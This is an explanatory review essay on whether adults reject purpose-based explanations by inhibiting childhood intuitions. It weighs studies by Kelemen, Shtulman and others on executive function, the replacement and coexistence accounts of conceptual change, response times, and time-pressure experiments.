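# Executive Function, Inhibition and the Rejection of Purpose-Based Explanations

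## Purpose-based explanations, executive function and the claim that links them

A purpose-based, or teleological, explanation accounts for why something exists or happens by what it is for or what it brings about. Young children accept such explanations for almost anything, but schooled adults are much more selective. When someone asks why a rock is pointy, a seven-year-old is likely to prefer the answer that the points stop animals from sitting on it, while an adult will usually cite erosion or some other physical process. Psychologists disagree about how this change happens. Perhaps adults learn how rocks form and drop the earlier idea. Some researchers think instead that adults still have the idea but suppress it with the help of mental abilities called executive function.

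In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) showed 48 children at an inner-city elementary school and 16 undergraduates pictures of prehistoric animals and of nonliving things from the places where the animals lived: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. Kelemen asked why each thing had its property and offered a physical answer and a purpose-based one, though participants could also suggest their own. For the rock, the physical answer was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The purpose-based answer was, for half the participants, that the points kept animals from sitting on the rock and smashing it and, for the other half, that itchy animals could scratch themselves on it. For nonliving things, first graders chose the purpose-based answer 71% of the time, second graders 75%, fourth graders 57% and adults 11%.

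The fourth graders, who were about ten, had no strong preference overall compared with the 50% expected from random choice. They chose the purpose 69% of the time when it served creatures, but 44% of the time when it served the rock or the sand itself. Kelemen then repeated the study with new participants, after telling them in purely physical terms how clouds form and asking them to think like scientists. Only the fourth graders' preferences shifted, so the younger children had probably not mistaken the questions for make-believe.

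### Where purposes explain and where they do not

When asked about part of an animal's body, such as its long neck, the adults in Kelemen's study still chose a purpose that served the animal 81% of the time. According to Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, adults with a Western education usually use purposes to explain artifacts (pencils are for writing), behaviour and body parts (ears are for hearing), but think purposes less fitting for nonliving nature.

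In 1976, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a test that sorts these cases well. A function explains a thing under two conditions: the thing must have that function as one of its effects, and it must exist or happen because it has that effect. Telephones meet both conditions, since they let people talk at a distance and people make them for that reason. Crossing the road to reach the other side also meets both, because the walker intends to get there before starting to walk. Eyes meet both without anyone's intention, since animals see because they have eyes, and eyes spread through populations because they let animals see. Rain meets only the first condition, because plants grow as a consequence of rain, but rain does not fall because plants grow and also falls on bare rock.

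A purpose-based explanation is unwarranted if science rejects it. An example is "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize". Plants do use the light, so a person who agrees with this sentence in a hurry may be agreeing with the part that is true.

Body parts are the disputed case. Biologists routinely explain them by their purposes, but Kelemen notes that some philosophers would drop such explanations from biology because they account for a trait by its own effects. Others use the word "function" more narrowly. For them, the heart's function is its current role in pumping blood, which does not explain why hearts exist. Purpose-based explanations of body parts pass Wright's test because natural selection preserves traits for what they do.

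Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, used Wright's test as the starting point for five experiments on which explanations people accept. Their participants accepted a purpose-based explanation only when the function had helped to bring about the thing being explained. Some also required the process to follow a general, predictable pattern. Judgements about purposes therefore depend on beliefs about how things came to be. Someone who believes that God sends rain to water the crops can accept "rain falls so that plants can grow" after long thought and with perfect self-control. Lombrozo and Carey also describe later work by Kelemen, who found that children tend to accept purposes for the same things that they think somebody made.

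Psychologists disagree about whether children start out explaining everything by its purpose. Frank Keil argued that children connect purposes with living things and artifacts from early on. In one of his experiments, second graders preferred a purpose as the explanation for why plants are green, but a physical cause for why emeralds are green. Kelemen objected to the wording of the purpose-based answer, which was that being green "helps there be more" of the thing, because people mostly talk about helping living things. Her own study used neutral wording and found a broad preference for purposes. The dispute also matters for adults, because if children never had a general preference for purposes, adults would have none left over from childhood to hold back.

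### Executive function and two ways to measure inhibition

Executive functions, as Diamond (2013), in *Executive Functions*, defines them, are the mental processes people need when running on autopilot or trusting instinct would be unwise or would not work. Researchers generally recognise three core ones:

- Inhibition is holding back a strong or habitual response so as to make another.
- Set-shifting, which Diamond calls cognitive flexibility, is switching between rules or ways of seeing a task. Varma, Van Boekel and colleagues (2023), in *Executive function predictors of science achievement in middle-school students*, measured it partly by having students join scattered dots in the order 1, A, 2, B and so on, and subtracting the time they took to join plain numbers.
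- Working memory is holding information in mind and using it over a few seconds, as when a person hears 6, 9, 4, 7 and repeats the numbers in ascending order.

The best-known test of inhibition is the Stroop task. A person sees colour names printed in coloured ink and has to name the ink colour. When the word "green" appears in red, the right response is "red". Years of reading make the word hard to ignore, so people answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. Researchers usually subtract the average response time when they match from the average when they clash. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds on matching words and 820 on clashing ones has an interference score of 120 milliseconds, and a smaller score counts as better inhibition. Subtracting removes much of the effect of differences in people's general speed.

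In the flanker task, a person sees a row of arrows and reports which way the middle one points. This is harder when the outer arrows point the other way than when all the arrows agree. The score is again a difference in time or errors. Varma and colleagues used a paper version for whole classrooms. On the first page, students circled "L" or "R" for 32 middle arrows with asterisks on either side. On the second, they did the same for 32 middle arrows with other arrows on either side, which pointed the opposite way in half the rows. The score was the time for the second page minus the time for the first.

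The Stroop and flanker tasks have a weakness as evidence about explanations. Diamond reports that researchers still disagree about whether such tasks require inhibition. Some hold that a person who keeps the goal ("name the ink") firmly enough in mind will act on it without separately suppressing anything. Diamond also distinguishes inhibition of attention and action from cognitive inhibition, the ability to keep out unwanted thoughts or memories. Scores for resisting distractions and for stopping habitual actions are closely correlated. Cognitive inhibition appears to be separate from both and is more closely related to working memory. A person who holds back a purpose-based explanation is presumably keeping out a thought, whereas the Stroop and flanker tasks measure responses to words and arrows. A weak correlation between those scores and people's judgements about explanations would therefore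 be only mild evidence against the idea that inhibition is involved.

### Cognitive reflection

Some studies measure cognitive reflection, a broader tendency to check and correct a first answer. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long a patch of lily pads took to cover half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 48. Many people think of 24 days, but the answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day.

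Each correct answer earns a point, so scores run from 0 to 3. Frederick found a mean score of 1.24 across 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, and a third scored 0. There is fair evidence that people tend to think of the wrong answer first. On another of the puzzles, about the price of a bat and a ball, people often crossed out the tempting answer and wrote the correct one beside it, but never the reverse. People who gave the tempting answer also thought the puzzle was easier. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who solved it guessed 62%.

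Inhibition alone will not solve the lily-pad puzzle, because a person who only suppressed "24" would have no answer. Shtulman and Young (2023), in *The development of cognitive reflection*, write that a solver probably also needs to notice that 24 does not fit the facts, go back over the problem, and reason to an answer that does fit. The original puzzles also require some skill with numbers, a common criticism of the test, so for children Shtulman and Young use questions without that kind of mathematics, such as "What do cows drink?", where the tempting answer is milk.

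CRT scores and executive function scores overlap, but neither can replace the other. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, suggest that the CRT captures a tendency to settle for the least mental effort, which tests of intelligence and executive function do not assess in the same way. A person may be able to override a first answer but seldom do so. Shtulman and Young also cite recent research finding that many people who solve CRT puzzles think of the right answer first and so have nothing to correct. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the person inhibited a wrong answer.

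### The suppression claim

Dual-process theories describe thinking as a fast default answer that a slower process may correct. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which quick, autonomous processes produce the default, and reflective thinking then replaces it or lets it stand. Evans and Stanovich define reflective thinking as thinking that draws heavily on working memory and lets people reason about hypothetical cases, and they treat slowness as only a typical feature. They reject as fallacies the assumptions that every fast answer is intuitive and that intuition is behind every error. In Steven Sloman's version, the intuitive and reflective processes run at the same time, and the thinker resolves any conflict between their results.

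The suppression claim applies the idea of a default and a correction to purposes. It is the claim that people who reject purpose-based explanations do so by inhibiting an intuition they still have. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, put forward a cautious version of the general idea when they suggest that purpose-based reasoning may be a default that resurfaces when people have few mental resources to spare. Spelled out, the suppression claim has four premises:

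1. Purpose-based explanations come to mind first.
2. They survive scientific education.
3. Rejecting them takes inhibition.
4. People with less inhibition, and people at moments when they have less of it to use, therefore accept more of them.

Each premise can be true even if the next one is false. For example, a child may think of purposes first and then lose the habit at school. This would fit the replacement account, in which learning a scientific theory eliminates the intuitive one by revising it. The suppression claim requires the rival coexistence account, in which the intuitive explanation survives alongside the scientific one and can still compete with it.

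The persistence of an incorrect belief does not show that people have to suppress it. Varma and colleagues go straight from the first claim to the second when they write that incorrect beliefs persist after people learn the science and "must be inhibited" in later reasoning. A well-practised scientific answer might be stronger than the incorrect belief and prevail without inhibition. An intuition can also fade by itself. Diamond describes an experiment in which preschoolers had to leave certain boxes shut. A delay helped them do so, even though a guessing game kept them too busy to work out the right response. The urge to open the box apparently faded while they waited. If the appeal of purpose-based explanations fades in the same way, an adult who takes a few more seconds may reject one with little active inhibition.

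If rejecting a purpose-based explanation takes inhibition, people may still not differ in their ability to do it, because it may take so little that nearly every healthy adult has enough. If they do differ, children and older people should accept more unwarranted explanations than young adults with the same knowledge, since inhibition, according to Diamond, keeps maturing through adolescence and declines noticeably in normal ageing. Among adults of the same age, those who show more interference on tests such as the Stroop task should also accept more of these explanations. Psychologists made this comparison in 2009. People should also accept more of them when they have to answer quickly.

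Those predictions could come true for other reasons. Children know less science than adults, and a person with a poor Stroop score may also have a weaker working memory. Time pressure is an especially imprecise test. Rottman et al. (2017) give the usual reason for using it, that rushing interrupts both careful thinking and inhibitory control and so exposes default biases. If people accept more purpose-based explanations when rushed, they may be less able to inhibit an intuition, or they may only have too little time to think about what the sentence means.

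## Whether a scientific explanation replaces the intuitive one or joins it

An adult who suppresses a purpose-based explanation must still have it. For a long time, most psychologists who studied how people learn science assumed that learners did not keep such ideas, a view known as the replacement account. Carey, in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, wrote that science teaching aims to give students new frameworks of knowledge to "replace the student's extant ideas". The standard statements of this account are Carey's 1985 book on how children come to understand living things and a 1994 chapter by Gopnik and Wellman, who compared children's learning to how scientists revise theories.

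In these models, learning changes the learner's concepts, not just the facts they believe. Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016) explain in *Bundles of Contradiction* that the old concepts turn into the new ones and so cease to exist. Young children, for instance, do not separate an object's density from its weight and size. Once a child separates them, the concept that mixed them is gone, and so is any explanation that depended on it. Carey has since put more emphasis on what learners gain. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2015) argue that children sometimes construct new ways of representing the world, which let them think things they could not think before. This could be true even if they lost nothing.

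According to the coexistence account, the intuitive theory survives after a person learns the scientific one. Evans, Legare and Rosengren defend this account, as do Shtulman and Lombrozo. In *The Magic of Mechanism*, Kelemen (2019) writes that intuitive frameworks are "often later suppressed but rarely erased", which combines the coexistence account with the further claim that the surviving frameworks are often suppressed.

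The replacement and coexistence accounts make different predictions about an adult who has learned the science. Suppose this person is asked whether the sun revolves around the Earth and whether it revolves around the moon. The answer to both questions is no, but the sun does appear to circle the Earth. If learning astronomy eliminated the childhood theory, the two questions should be equally easy. If the theory survives, the person should take longer over the first question and get it wrong more often. The accounts also make different predictions about people who lose their scientific knowledge. These people should return to the childhood theory if it survived, and otherwise should be unable to answer or make errors of no particular kind.

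This last prediction is a weaker test than it looks, because people who have forgotten the science could arrive at the childhood explanation again from the same appearances that first suggested it. In a 2007 study, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik found that people with Alzheimer's disease were more likely than healthy older adults to accept, and even to prefer, purpose-based explanations, such as that rain exists "so that plants and animals have water for drinking and growing". Shtulman and Lombrozo count this study among the most direct evidence for coexistence. But the disease damages people's knowledge of causes as well as their self-control, so the result shows a loss of knowledge at least as much as a loss of inhibition.

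### Kinds of coexistence

People sometimes hold a scientific theory alongside an intuitive one that is wrong but not supernatural. According to Shtulman and Lombrozo, many people who have passed university mechanics courses still think that a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out. Others who have passed astronomy courses still think that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the sun. They solve exam problems correctly but return to the older idea when they draw or explain something informally.

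In other cases the rival explanation is supernatural. Legare and Gelman asked Sesotho-speaking adults in South Africa how likely unprotected sex, witchcraft, the displeasure of ancestors and other things were to have caused a case of AIDS. Most accepted both biological and supernatural causes, without suppressing either, though they understood well how the disease spreads. Other people reject the supernatural explanation but still seem influenced by it. In a study by Bering, even people who denied an afterlife took longer to agree that wanting and knowing stop at death than to agree that hunger does.

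People combine explanations in several ways. Some rank the causes, treating germs as the immediate cause of an illness and witchcraft as the more distant one. Others use different explanations for different cases. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, mention people who use evolution to explain "lower organisms" and God to explain humans. They suspect that few people reconcile explanations in such ways, because people must first notice the discrepancy and think about it. Others blend the two explanations. Kelemen describes students who use the words "evolution", "selection" and "fitness" but imagine species changing because they need to.

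A person who believes that God sends rain for the crops may also know that rain comes from condensing water vapour, so researchers cannot assume that someone who agrees with a purpose-based explanation is unaware of the scientific one.

### Evidence from response times

Young children often say that plants are not alive and that moving things such as clouds are. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, tested whether adults still have some trace of this. Participants classified things named by written words as living or nonliving as fast as they could. Undergraduates were slower and less accurate for plants than for animals. They also had more trouble with natural nonliving things than with artifacts, and with moving things than with still ones.

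University biology professors then did the same task. They had significantly less trouble with plants than the students did, but they still had some. Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology* reported that they did little better than undergraduates on nonliving things such as clouds and rivers.

These results might have been peculiar to ideas about life. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, therefore wrote 200 statements covering ten areas of science and mathematics, from fractions and germs to evolution and waves. They chose five relations in each area and wrote four statements for each relation. For density, the four were:

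- Steel is denser than foam, which is true according to both science and intuition.
- Foam is denser than brick, which is false according to both.
- Ice is denser than water, which is intuitively true but scientifically false.
- Cold pennies are denser than hot pennies, which is intuitively false but scientifically true.

Because all four statements have the same form, differences in wording or complexity are unlikely to explain why people find some harder than others. Half are true, so a participant gains nothing by favouring one answer.

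Sixty-five undergraduates judged the statements as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Averaged over the ten areas, they answered correctly about 84% of the time when the scientific and intuitive answers matched and 63% when they conflicted. They were also slower in all ten areas when the answers conflicted, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The difference ranged from 102 milliseconds for inheritance to 600 milliseconds for fractions. The pattern remained after wrong answers were removed.

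The published figures for the average slowing are inconsistent. The overall means are 3,324 and 3,765 milliseconds, a difference of 441, but the differences for the ten areas average only 338. Shtulman and Valcarcel report greater slowing in areas that people usually master later, such as evolution and mechanics (507 milliseconds, against 375 in the others), and infer that the two theories conflict more there. But the figures for the separate areas show the reverse, with averages of about 300 milliseconds for the later areas and 376 for the earlier ones. The general slowing is much better supported than this comparison.

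In a larger study that Shtulman and Valcarcel published in 2012, 150 college students judged 200 statements, according to Scientific American. As in the earlier report, the students were slower and less accurate in all ten areas when science and intuition conflicted. Shtulman concludes in the paper, as quoted in Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*, that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions.

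None of this evidence is about purposes. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill asked only whether things were alive. None of the 40 sample statements that Shtulman and Valcarcel printed in 2011 gives a purpose for anything, and the ones about evolution are about which creatures humans descended from. The two studies therefore don't test whether purpose-based explanations survive schooling, but they make it more plausible by suggesting that other childhood ideas do.

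### Could replacement still explain the slowing?

A defender of replacement can answer that many of these students had not finished learning the science. In the 2011 study, they judged only 47% of the counterintuitive statements about evolution correctly, no better than guessing. Shtulman and Lombrozo compare such learners to someone who starts repainting a house and stops midway. On this view, the students would have a single muddled theory, partly old and partly new.

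Shtulman and Lombrozo reply that experts show the same pattern. In a study by Shtulman and Harrington, science professors were more accurate than undergraduates on counterintuitive statements but no faster, even after three or more decades in their careers. The reply is weaker than it seems because, as Shtulman and Young (2024) point out in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, a professor is an expert in only some of the ten areas. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think no more often than anyone else about whether plants are alive.

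The slowing lasts for most of a lifetime. *Tensions between science and intuition across the lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) compared 104 younger adults (mean age about 20) with 48 older adults (mean age 65). The older group was just as accurate but slowed down more on counterintuitive statements. Weaker inhibition could explain the greater slowing, but so could a general loss of speed, since a person who takes 30% longer on every statement will also show a 30% larger difference between easy and hard ones.

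People may also hesitate over "mushrooms are alive" without relying on any theory, because they seldom hear the two ideas together. Association probably also explains why the idea that cows drink milk is tempting. People are unlikely to have a theory that cows drink milk, but they have encountered cows and milk together many times.

Shtulman and Legare compared these explanations by having 134 undergraduates judge statements such as "air has weight" and "bacteria have DNA". They measured how often the words in each statement occur together in ordinary language, and collected ratings of whether the things described have features that matter in the intuitive theories. Both measures helped predict speed and accuracy, but the ratings explained three to five times as much of the variation. This is good evidence that people's hesitation has to do with their beliefs about the world as well as with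 how familiar the word pairings are.

The gap between the two accounts has narrowed. Kelemen classes Stella Vosniadou's framework theory as a replacement account. The theory holds that children's early beliefs form a fairly coherent system that schooling has to restructure. But *Changing Pre-Service Teachers’ Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning* (2025) describes it as a theory of slow change during which conflicting beliefs may coexist. On that reading, the two accounts still disagree about whether the conflict ever ends. The professors' results suggest that for some ideas it lasts a very long time.

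### Coexistence without suppression

Even if the intuitive and scientific explanations coexist for life, that would not show that people suppress the intuitive one. A biology student might say that a man exercises in order to get bigger muscles, but deny that a virus mutated in order to spread better. *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* (2024) describes lessons that used this pair of examples to teach when purpose-based explanations are appropriate. The student has both kinds of explanation, and context may determine which one comes to mind. If the word "virus" immediately brings random mutation to mind, the student has no purpose-based explanation to suppress.

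People may also choose whichever explanation comes to mind more easily. Repetition makes statements easier to process and therefore more believable, and *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) presents evidence that knowing the facts does not prevent this. Repetition could sometimes favour science, since an adult who has often heard that erosion shapes rocks may find this explanation easier than any story about animals.

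Alternatively, both explanations may come to mind at once, and the stronger one may determine the answer. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) discusses models of reasoning in which a person starts with several intuitions, including logical ones, and the answer depends on their relative strength. For a geologist, an explanation based on erosion may be the stronger intuition.

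Finally, a person may think of both explanations and compare the evidence for them. Somebody who concludes that animals' habits could not have shaped a rock has sufficient reason to reject a purpose-based explanation of its shape, which is consistent with what Lombrozo and Carey found. The comparison takes effort and working memory, but the person need not inhibit either explanation to make it.

Which of these is most common may depend on why intuitive theories survive. Shtulman and Lombrozo consider that the theories may be left over from ways of thinking that people are born with, or may belong to a fast, automatic kind of thinking that lessons do not affect. They think it more likely that people keep the theories because they remain useful. Many householders, for example, wrongly think a thermostat works like a valve, letting in more heat the further it is turned. This theory can work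 well enough day to day, and may even lead them to manage their heating better than someone who has the right theory but ignores draughts and uneven rooms. Similarly, it is easier to say how a long neck helps a giraffe today than to reconstruct the ancestors, drawbacks and selection pressures that produced it. People who keep a theory because it is useful need to suppress it, at most, when it comes to mind in the wrong place.

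Supporters of coexistence compare it to knowing more than one language, but in different ways. Kelemen likens intuitive theories to a first language, which people have to inhibit while they learn a second and which later causes predictable mistakes even in fluent speakers. Shtulman and Lombrozo point instead to people who know several languages and pick the one that suits the task, going back to a weaker language for tasks they first learned in it. Both comparisons could be right about different people, or about the same person on different occasions.

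### Whether slower answers are a sign of inhibition

Shtulman and Valcarcel conclude from their response times that people's old theories are "suppressed, not supplanted". The slower responses are evidence that the old theories persist, but a further argument is needed to show that people suppress them. Shtulman and Young come closest to supplying one. They reason that if scientific pictures or lessons stop the intuition from arising, people should respond to counterintuitive statements both more accurately and faster. If the intuition still arises and people only get better at choosing the scientific answer, they should become more accurate but no faster.

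In the first of two experiments, 100 undergraduates judged 480 statements, such as "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight". Between statements, some saw scientific diagrams, some saw everyday photographs and some saw no pictures. The diagrams made people slightly more accurate but no faster. Across all three groups, correct answers took 1,064 milliseconds for counterintuitive statements and 940 for intuitive ones.

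In the second experiment, 138 undergraduates judged statements about life and matter before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of these topics. In the topic they had studied, their accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%. The difference in response time between the two kinds of statement also shrank, from 138 to 101 milliseconds on average, but it shrank about as much in the topic they had not studied. Practice with the task therefore explains the change better than the tutorial does. Shtulman and Young conclude that the tutorial helped people resolve the conflict but did not prevent it. They add, partly on the basis of brain imaging, that resolving it appears to require inhibition.

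However, competition can slow people down without inhibition. Suppose a person answers as soon as the support for one answer exceeds the support for the other by nine units. For "bricks have weight", support for "true" grows by ten units a second and nothing supports "false", so the person answers after 0.9 seconds. For "bubbles have weight", scientific knowledge still adds ten units a second to "true", but intuition adds one to "false". The lead now grows by nine units a second, so the person answers after one second. This delay of 100 milliseconds is close to the one Shtulman and Young measured, and it occurs without the person reducing the support for the intuitive answer.

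The tutorial results count against this simplest version. If the lesson had raised the support from science to 12 units a second, the delay should have fallen to about 70 milliseconds, but Shtulman and Young found that teaching had no such effect. Another explanation that doesn't involve inhibition fits better. Most people can agree from experience that bricks have weight. For bubbles, they may have to recall that all matter has weight and work out that a bubble is matter. These extra steps would take time even if no intuition opposed them. A tutorial that reminded people of the rule would make them more likely to get the steps right, but not necessarily faster at them.

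People also slow down when they give the wrong answer. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025) reports that people take longer and feel less confident when logic conflicts with belief, whether or not they give the logical answer. In the argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", for example, the conclusion is true but does not follow. Researchers usually take the delay to mean that a person has noticed the conflict and thought about it. If people who give the intuitive answer are slow too, the delay cannot show that a person successfully inhibited that answer.

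Holstein, Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Conflict Monitoring Abilities Predict Children's Revision of an Intuitive Theory*, found something similar in 177 German children aged five to nine. The children predicted which of two objects would displace more water and then learned whether they were right. Older children took longer over their wrong predictions, and their pupils widened more at surprising outcomes. The researchers treat both as signs that a child has noticed a conflict. Children who were better at noticing conflicts changed their beliefs faster. A slow answer in this task seems to be an early sign of learning, and may reflect revising an intuitive theory more than suppressing it.

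### Recent challenges to the idea of two stored theories

In *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, Rissman and Liu (2025) studied how much people differ in their difficulty with plants on the living-or-nonliving task. Researchers who use the task have usually treated this difficulty as a remnant of childhood that nearly everybody shares. Rissman and Liu gave the task twice to 169 English-speaking Americans. The gap between a person's results for animals and for plants in the first session predicted the gap in the second, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The gap also predicted attitudes, such as whether people thought humans have a right to extract natural resources.

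The link with attitudes suggests that at least part of the stable gap reflects lasting differences in how people think about nature, although a stable weakness in inhibition could also contribute. Someone who hesitates over whether a petunia is alive may have a somewhat different idea of life from someone who doesn't, and the same could be true of people who differ over whether nature has purposes.

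Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the “Theory-theory” of Understanding a Mistake*, reject an assumption shared by the replacement and coexistence accounts, that people understand things by storing theories in their heads. On their view, people improvise explanations to suit the situation, and the coherent theories of science exist in public forms such as equations, texts and simulations. They argue that this is why people's intuitions are so full of gaps and contradictions. If they are right, an adult who says that rain falls for the sake of plants may be improvising from the everyday habit of explaining what people do by what they want, rather than drawing on a theory left over from childhood.

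Myers and Chater offer an argument but no new experiment, and some of the evidence fits it poorly. Shtulman and Lombrozo report that students' mistaken ideas about evolution are internally consistent and explain a wide range of facts, which would be surprising if the students were loosely improvising. But people who improvise from the same cues and habits could also arrive at similar answers repeatedly. Even if people do improvise, they might have to stop a half-formed answer before giving a better one, so inhibition could matter even if there is no stored theory to inhibit.

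## What judgements under time pressure show about inhibition

Most of the experimental evidence for the suppression claim comes from tests under time pressure. If inhibition takes time, people who have to answer quickly should accept more purpose-based explanations. In these experiments, one group judges each statement within a few seconds and another judges the same statements without time pressure. Some statements give unwarranted purposes, such as "earthworms tunnel underground in order to aerate the soil". If the hurried group accepts more of these, researchers infer that the unhurried group was suppressing a tendency to accept them.

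Time pressure can cause mistakes without affecting inhibition, so researchers add control statements that are plainly true or plainly false. People don't need inhibition to reject the idea that Post-it notes are sticky because they are yellow, so if time pressure only makes people careless, it should affect these judgements too. The results support the argument for inhibition only if time pressure affects judgements of purpose-based statements more than judgements of the controls, and psychologists disagree about whether the experiments have shown this.

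### The increase under time pressure

Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset reported two such experiments in *The human function compunction* (*Cognition*, 2009). In Study 1, 121 undergraduates accepted 47% of the unwarranted purpose-based statements when they had 3.2 seconds for each, 36% when they had 5 seconds and 29% when they had no time limit. They judged more than 90% of the control statements correctly.

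Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, point out that the students read the statements on an overhead screen and ticked boxes on paper, so they could finish answering after a statement had disappeared. This may be why they stayed accurate on the controls. It does not explain why they still accepted more purpose-based explanations, so the 2009 result remains fairly good evidence that time pressure especially affects judgements of these explanations. But a tendency to approve of more statements when rushed could also produce the result. It would raise accuracy on the true controls and lower it on the false ones, so combined accuracy would change little.

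The percentages also limit how much inhibition could explain. Students with no time limit accepted 29% of the statements, and presumably were not inhibiting those. Students with 3.2 seconds rejected 53%, perhaps because they inhibited the purpose-based explanations very quickly, or perhaps because those explanations never appealed to them. In Study 2, Kelemen and Rosset included statements that they classed as explicit beliefs, and participants accepted over 70% of these at every speed. Educated adults therefore believe some purpose-based explanations and do not inhibit them.

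Scientific training does not remove the effect of time pressure. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) found that scientists at leading American universities accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations when hurried, though they remained highly accurate on the control items. They accepted fewer of these explanations overall than undergraduates did, but about as many as humanities scholars.

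These participants all lived in a country where many people believe in a creator, so they might have picked up purpose-based explanations from religious talk. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, gave the task in Mandarin to 105 students in Beijing, most of whom did not believe in gods. They set the time limit at 5.3 seconds, which a pilot study suggested was just enough to read and answer. They also matched the controls to the purpose-based statements for reading time. Time pressure raised errors by 14 percentage points on the purpose-based statements and by 6 on the controls.

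Rottman and colleagues, who include Kelemen, use this difference to answer the objection that hurry simply makes people careless. They argue that people need inhibition to reject a purpose-based explanation but not to judge a control, so when hurry interferes with inhibition, only their judgements of purpose-based explanations get worse. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). They also mention that an unpublished study by members of the same group failed to replicate the effect of time pressure.

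In a more recent experiment with a much tighter limit, Davenport and Coley had some of 157 American students answer within 2 seconds and the rest wait 10 seconds before answering. The hurried students accepted an average of 5.86 of the 9 unwarranted purposes, and those who waited accepted 4.52. The students who waited still accepted about half, although 10 seconds should be enough time to inhibit an intuition.

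Before the task, some students had read a short text about where purpose-based explanations are and are not appropriate. They accepted fewer such explanations than students who had read something unrelated (4.66 against 5.55), although Davenport and Coley had expected the text to put purposes in students' minds and make them accept more. If the text worked by prompting students to inhibit an intuition, it should have helped most when they had time to do so. Davenport and Coley found no significant difference in how much it helped the hurried and delayed groups, although the sample was small for detecting one. The text may instead have changed which statements the students thought were correct.

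### Who is left after the exclusions

It is well established that people accept more purpose-based explanations when they are hurried. Roberts and two colleagues question whether the increase has anything to do with inhibition. Two of the three had earlier taken the standard view in *Teleology and the intentions of supernatural agents* (Roberts, Wastell and Polito, 2020), which treated hurried answers as a measure of implicit belief.

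The 2022 paper in *Collabra: Psychology* reports two studies with preregistered predictions. The participants were 273 native English speakers recruited online in Study 1 and 250 psychology students in Study 2. They judged 28 unwarranted purpose-based explanations, 35 plainly false statements and 35 plainly true ones, either with no time limit or within 3.2 seconds.

Researchers who use this task usually exclude people who do badly on the controls or miss too many statements, since such people may not have been reading. Roberts and colleagues applied the usual cutoffs. Participants had to answer at least 80% of the controls correctly, and those in the hurried group also had to answer at least 75% of the purpose-based statements in time. In Study 1, they excluded 62 people from the hurried group and 11 from the unhurried group. In Study 2, they excluded 76 hurried students and 6 unhurried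 ones, which left 49 and 119.

The uneven exclusions undermine the experiment's design. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but they may not stay alike after three-fifths of one and a twentieth of the other are removed. The people removed had lower cognitive reflection scores than those who stayed, and people with low scores tended to accept more purpose-based explanations. Roberts and colleagues infer that the exclusions probably make the effect of hurry on accepting these explanations look smaller than it is.

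The rules also distort the comparison with the controls. Someone who judges controls accurately only without time pressure would be kept in the unhurried group but excluded from the hurried one. The more time pressure impairs people's judgements of controls, the more of that impairment the 80% rule hides. High accuracy on controls among the remaining participants is therefore weak evidence that time pressure doesn't affect these judgements. The Beijing study is less open to this criticism because its main analysis included everyone, and excluding the 11 least accurate students did not change the pattern.

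### Percentage points or odds

Even with the right people in each group, researchers have to decide how to compare changes in judgements of purpose-based statements with changes in judgements of control statements. In Study 1, the participants who met the criteria made errors by accepting purpose-based or plainly false statements and by rejecting plainly true ones.

| Type of statement | Errors with no limit | Errors at 3.2 seconds | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds | Standardised effect (d) |
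|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purpose | 38% | 55% | 17 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Plainly false | 5% | 14% | about 8 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| Plainly true | 5% | 10% | 5 | 0.7 | 0.78 |

Hurry raised acceptance of purpose-based explanations from 38% to 55%, and of plainly false statements from 5% to 14%. The first increase is about twice as large in percentage points, but the second is the larger proportional change in odds. The odds of accepting a purpose-based explanation doubled, from 0.61 (38 to 62) to 1.22 (55 to 45), while the odds of accepting a plainly false statement tripled, from 0.05 (5 to 95) to 0.16 (14 to 86). Log-odds are the natural logarithms of these odds, so a doubling is always a rise of about 0.7 and a tripling a rise of about 1.1.

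The two measures give different results because people make almost no errors on the control statements when they aren't hurried. Suppose hurry raised the log-odds of accepting every statement by exactly 1. Acceptance would rise from 5% to about 13% for a control statement, a change of 8 points, and from 38% to about 62% for a purpose-based one, a change of 24 points. Someone comparing percentage points would conclude that hurry has a special effect on purpose-based explanations, even though it shifted the log-odds of every statement equally.

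The right measure depends on how hurry affects people's answers. If people guess on some statements and otherwise answer as they would at leisure, percentage points are the natural measure. The errors on the true and false controls in Study 1 would then imply that hurried people guessed about 16% of the time and that about 63% of their guesses were "true". This much guessing would raise acceptance of purpose-based explanations only from 38% to about 42%. The actual figure was 55%, so something specific to purpose-based explanations would have to account for the rest of the rise, and inhibition could be it.

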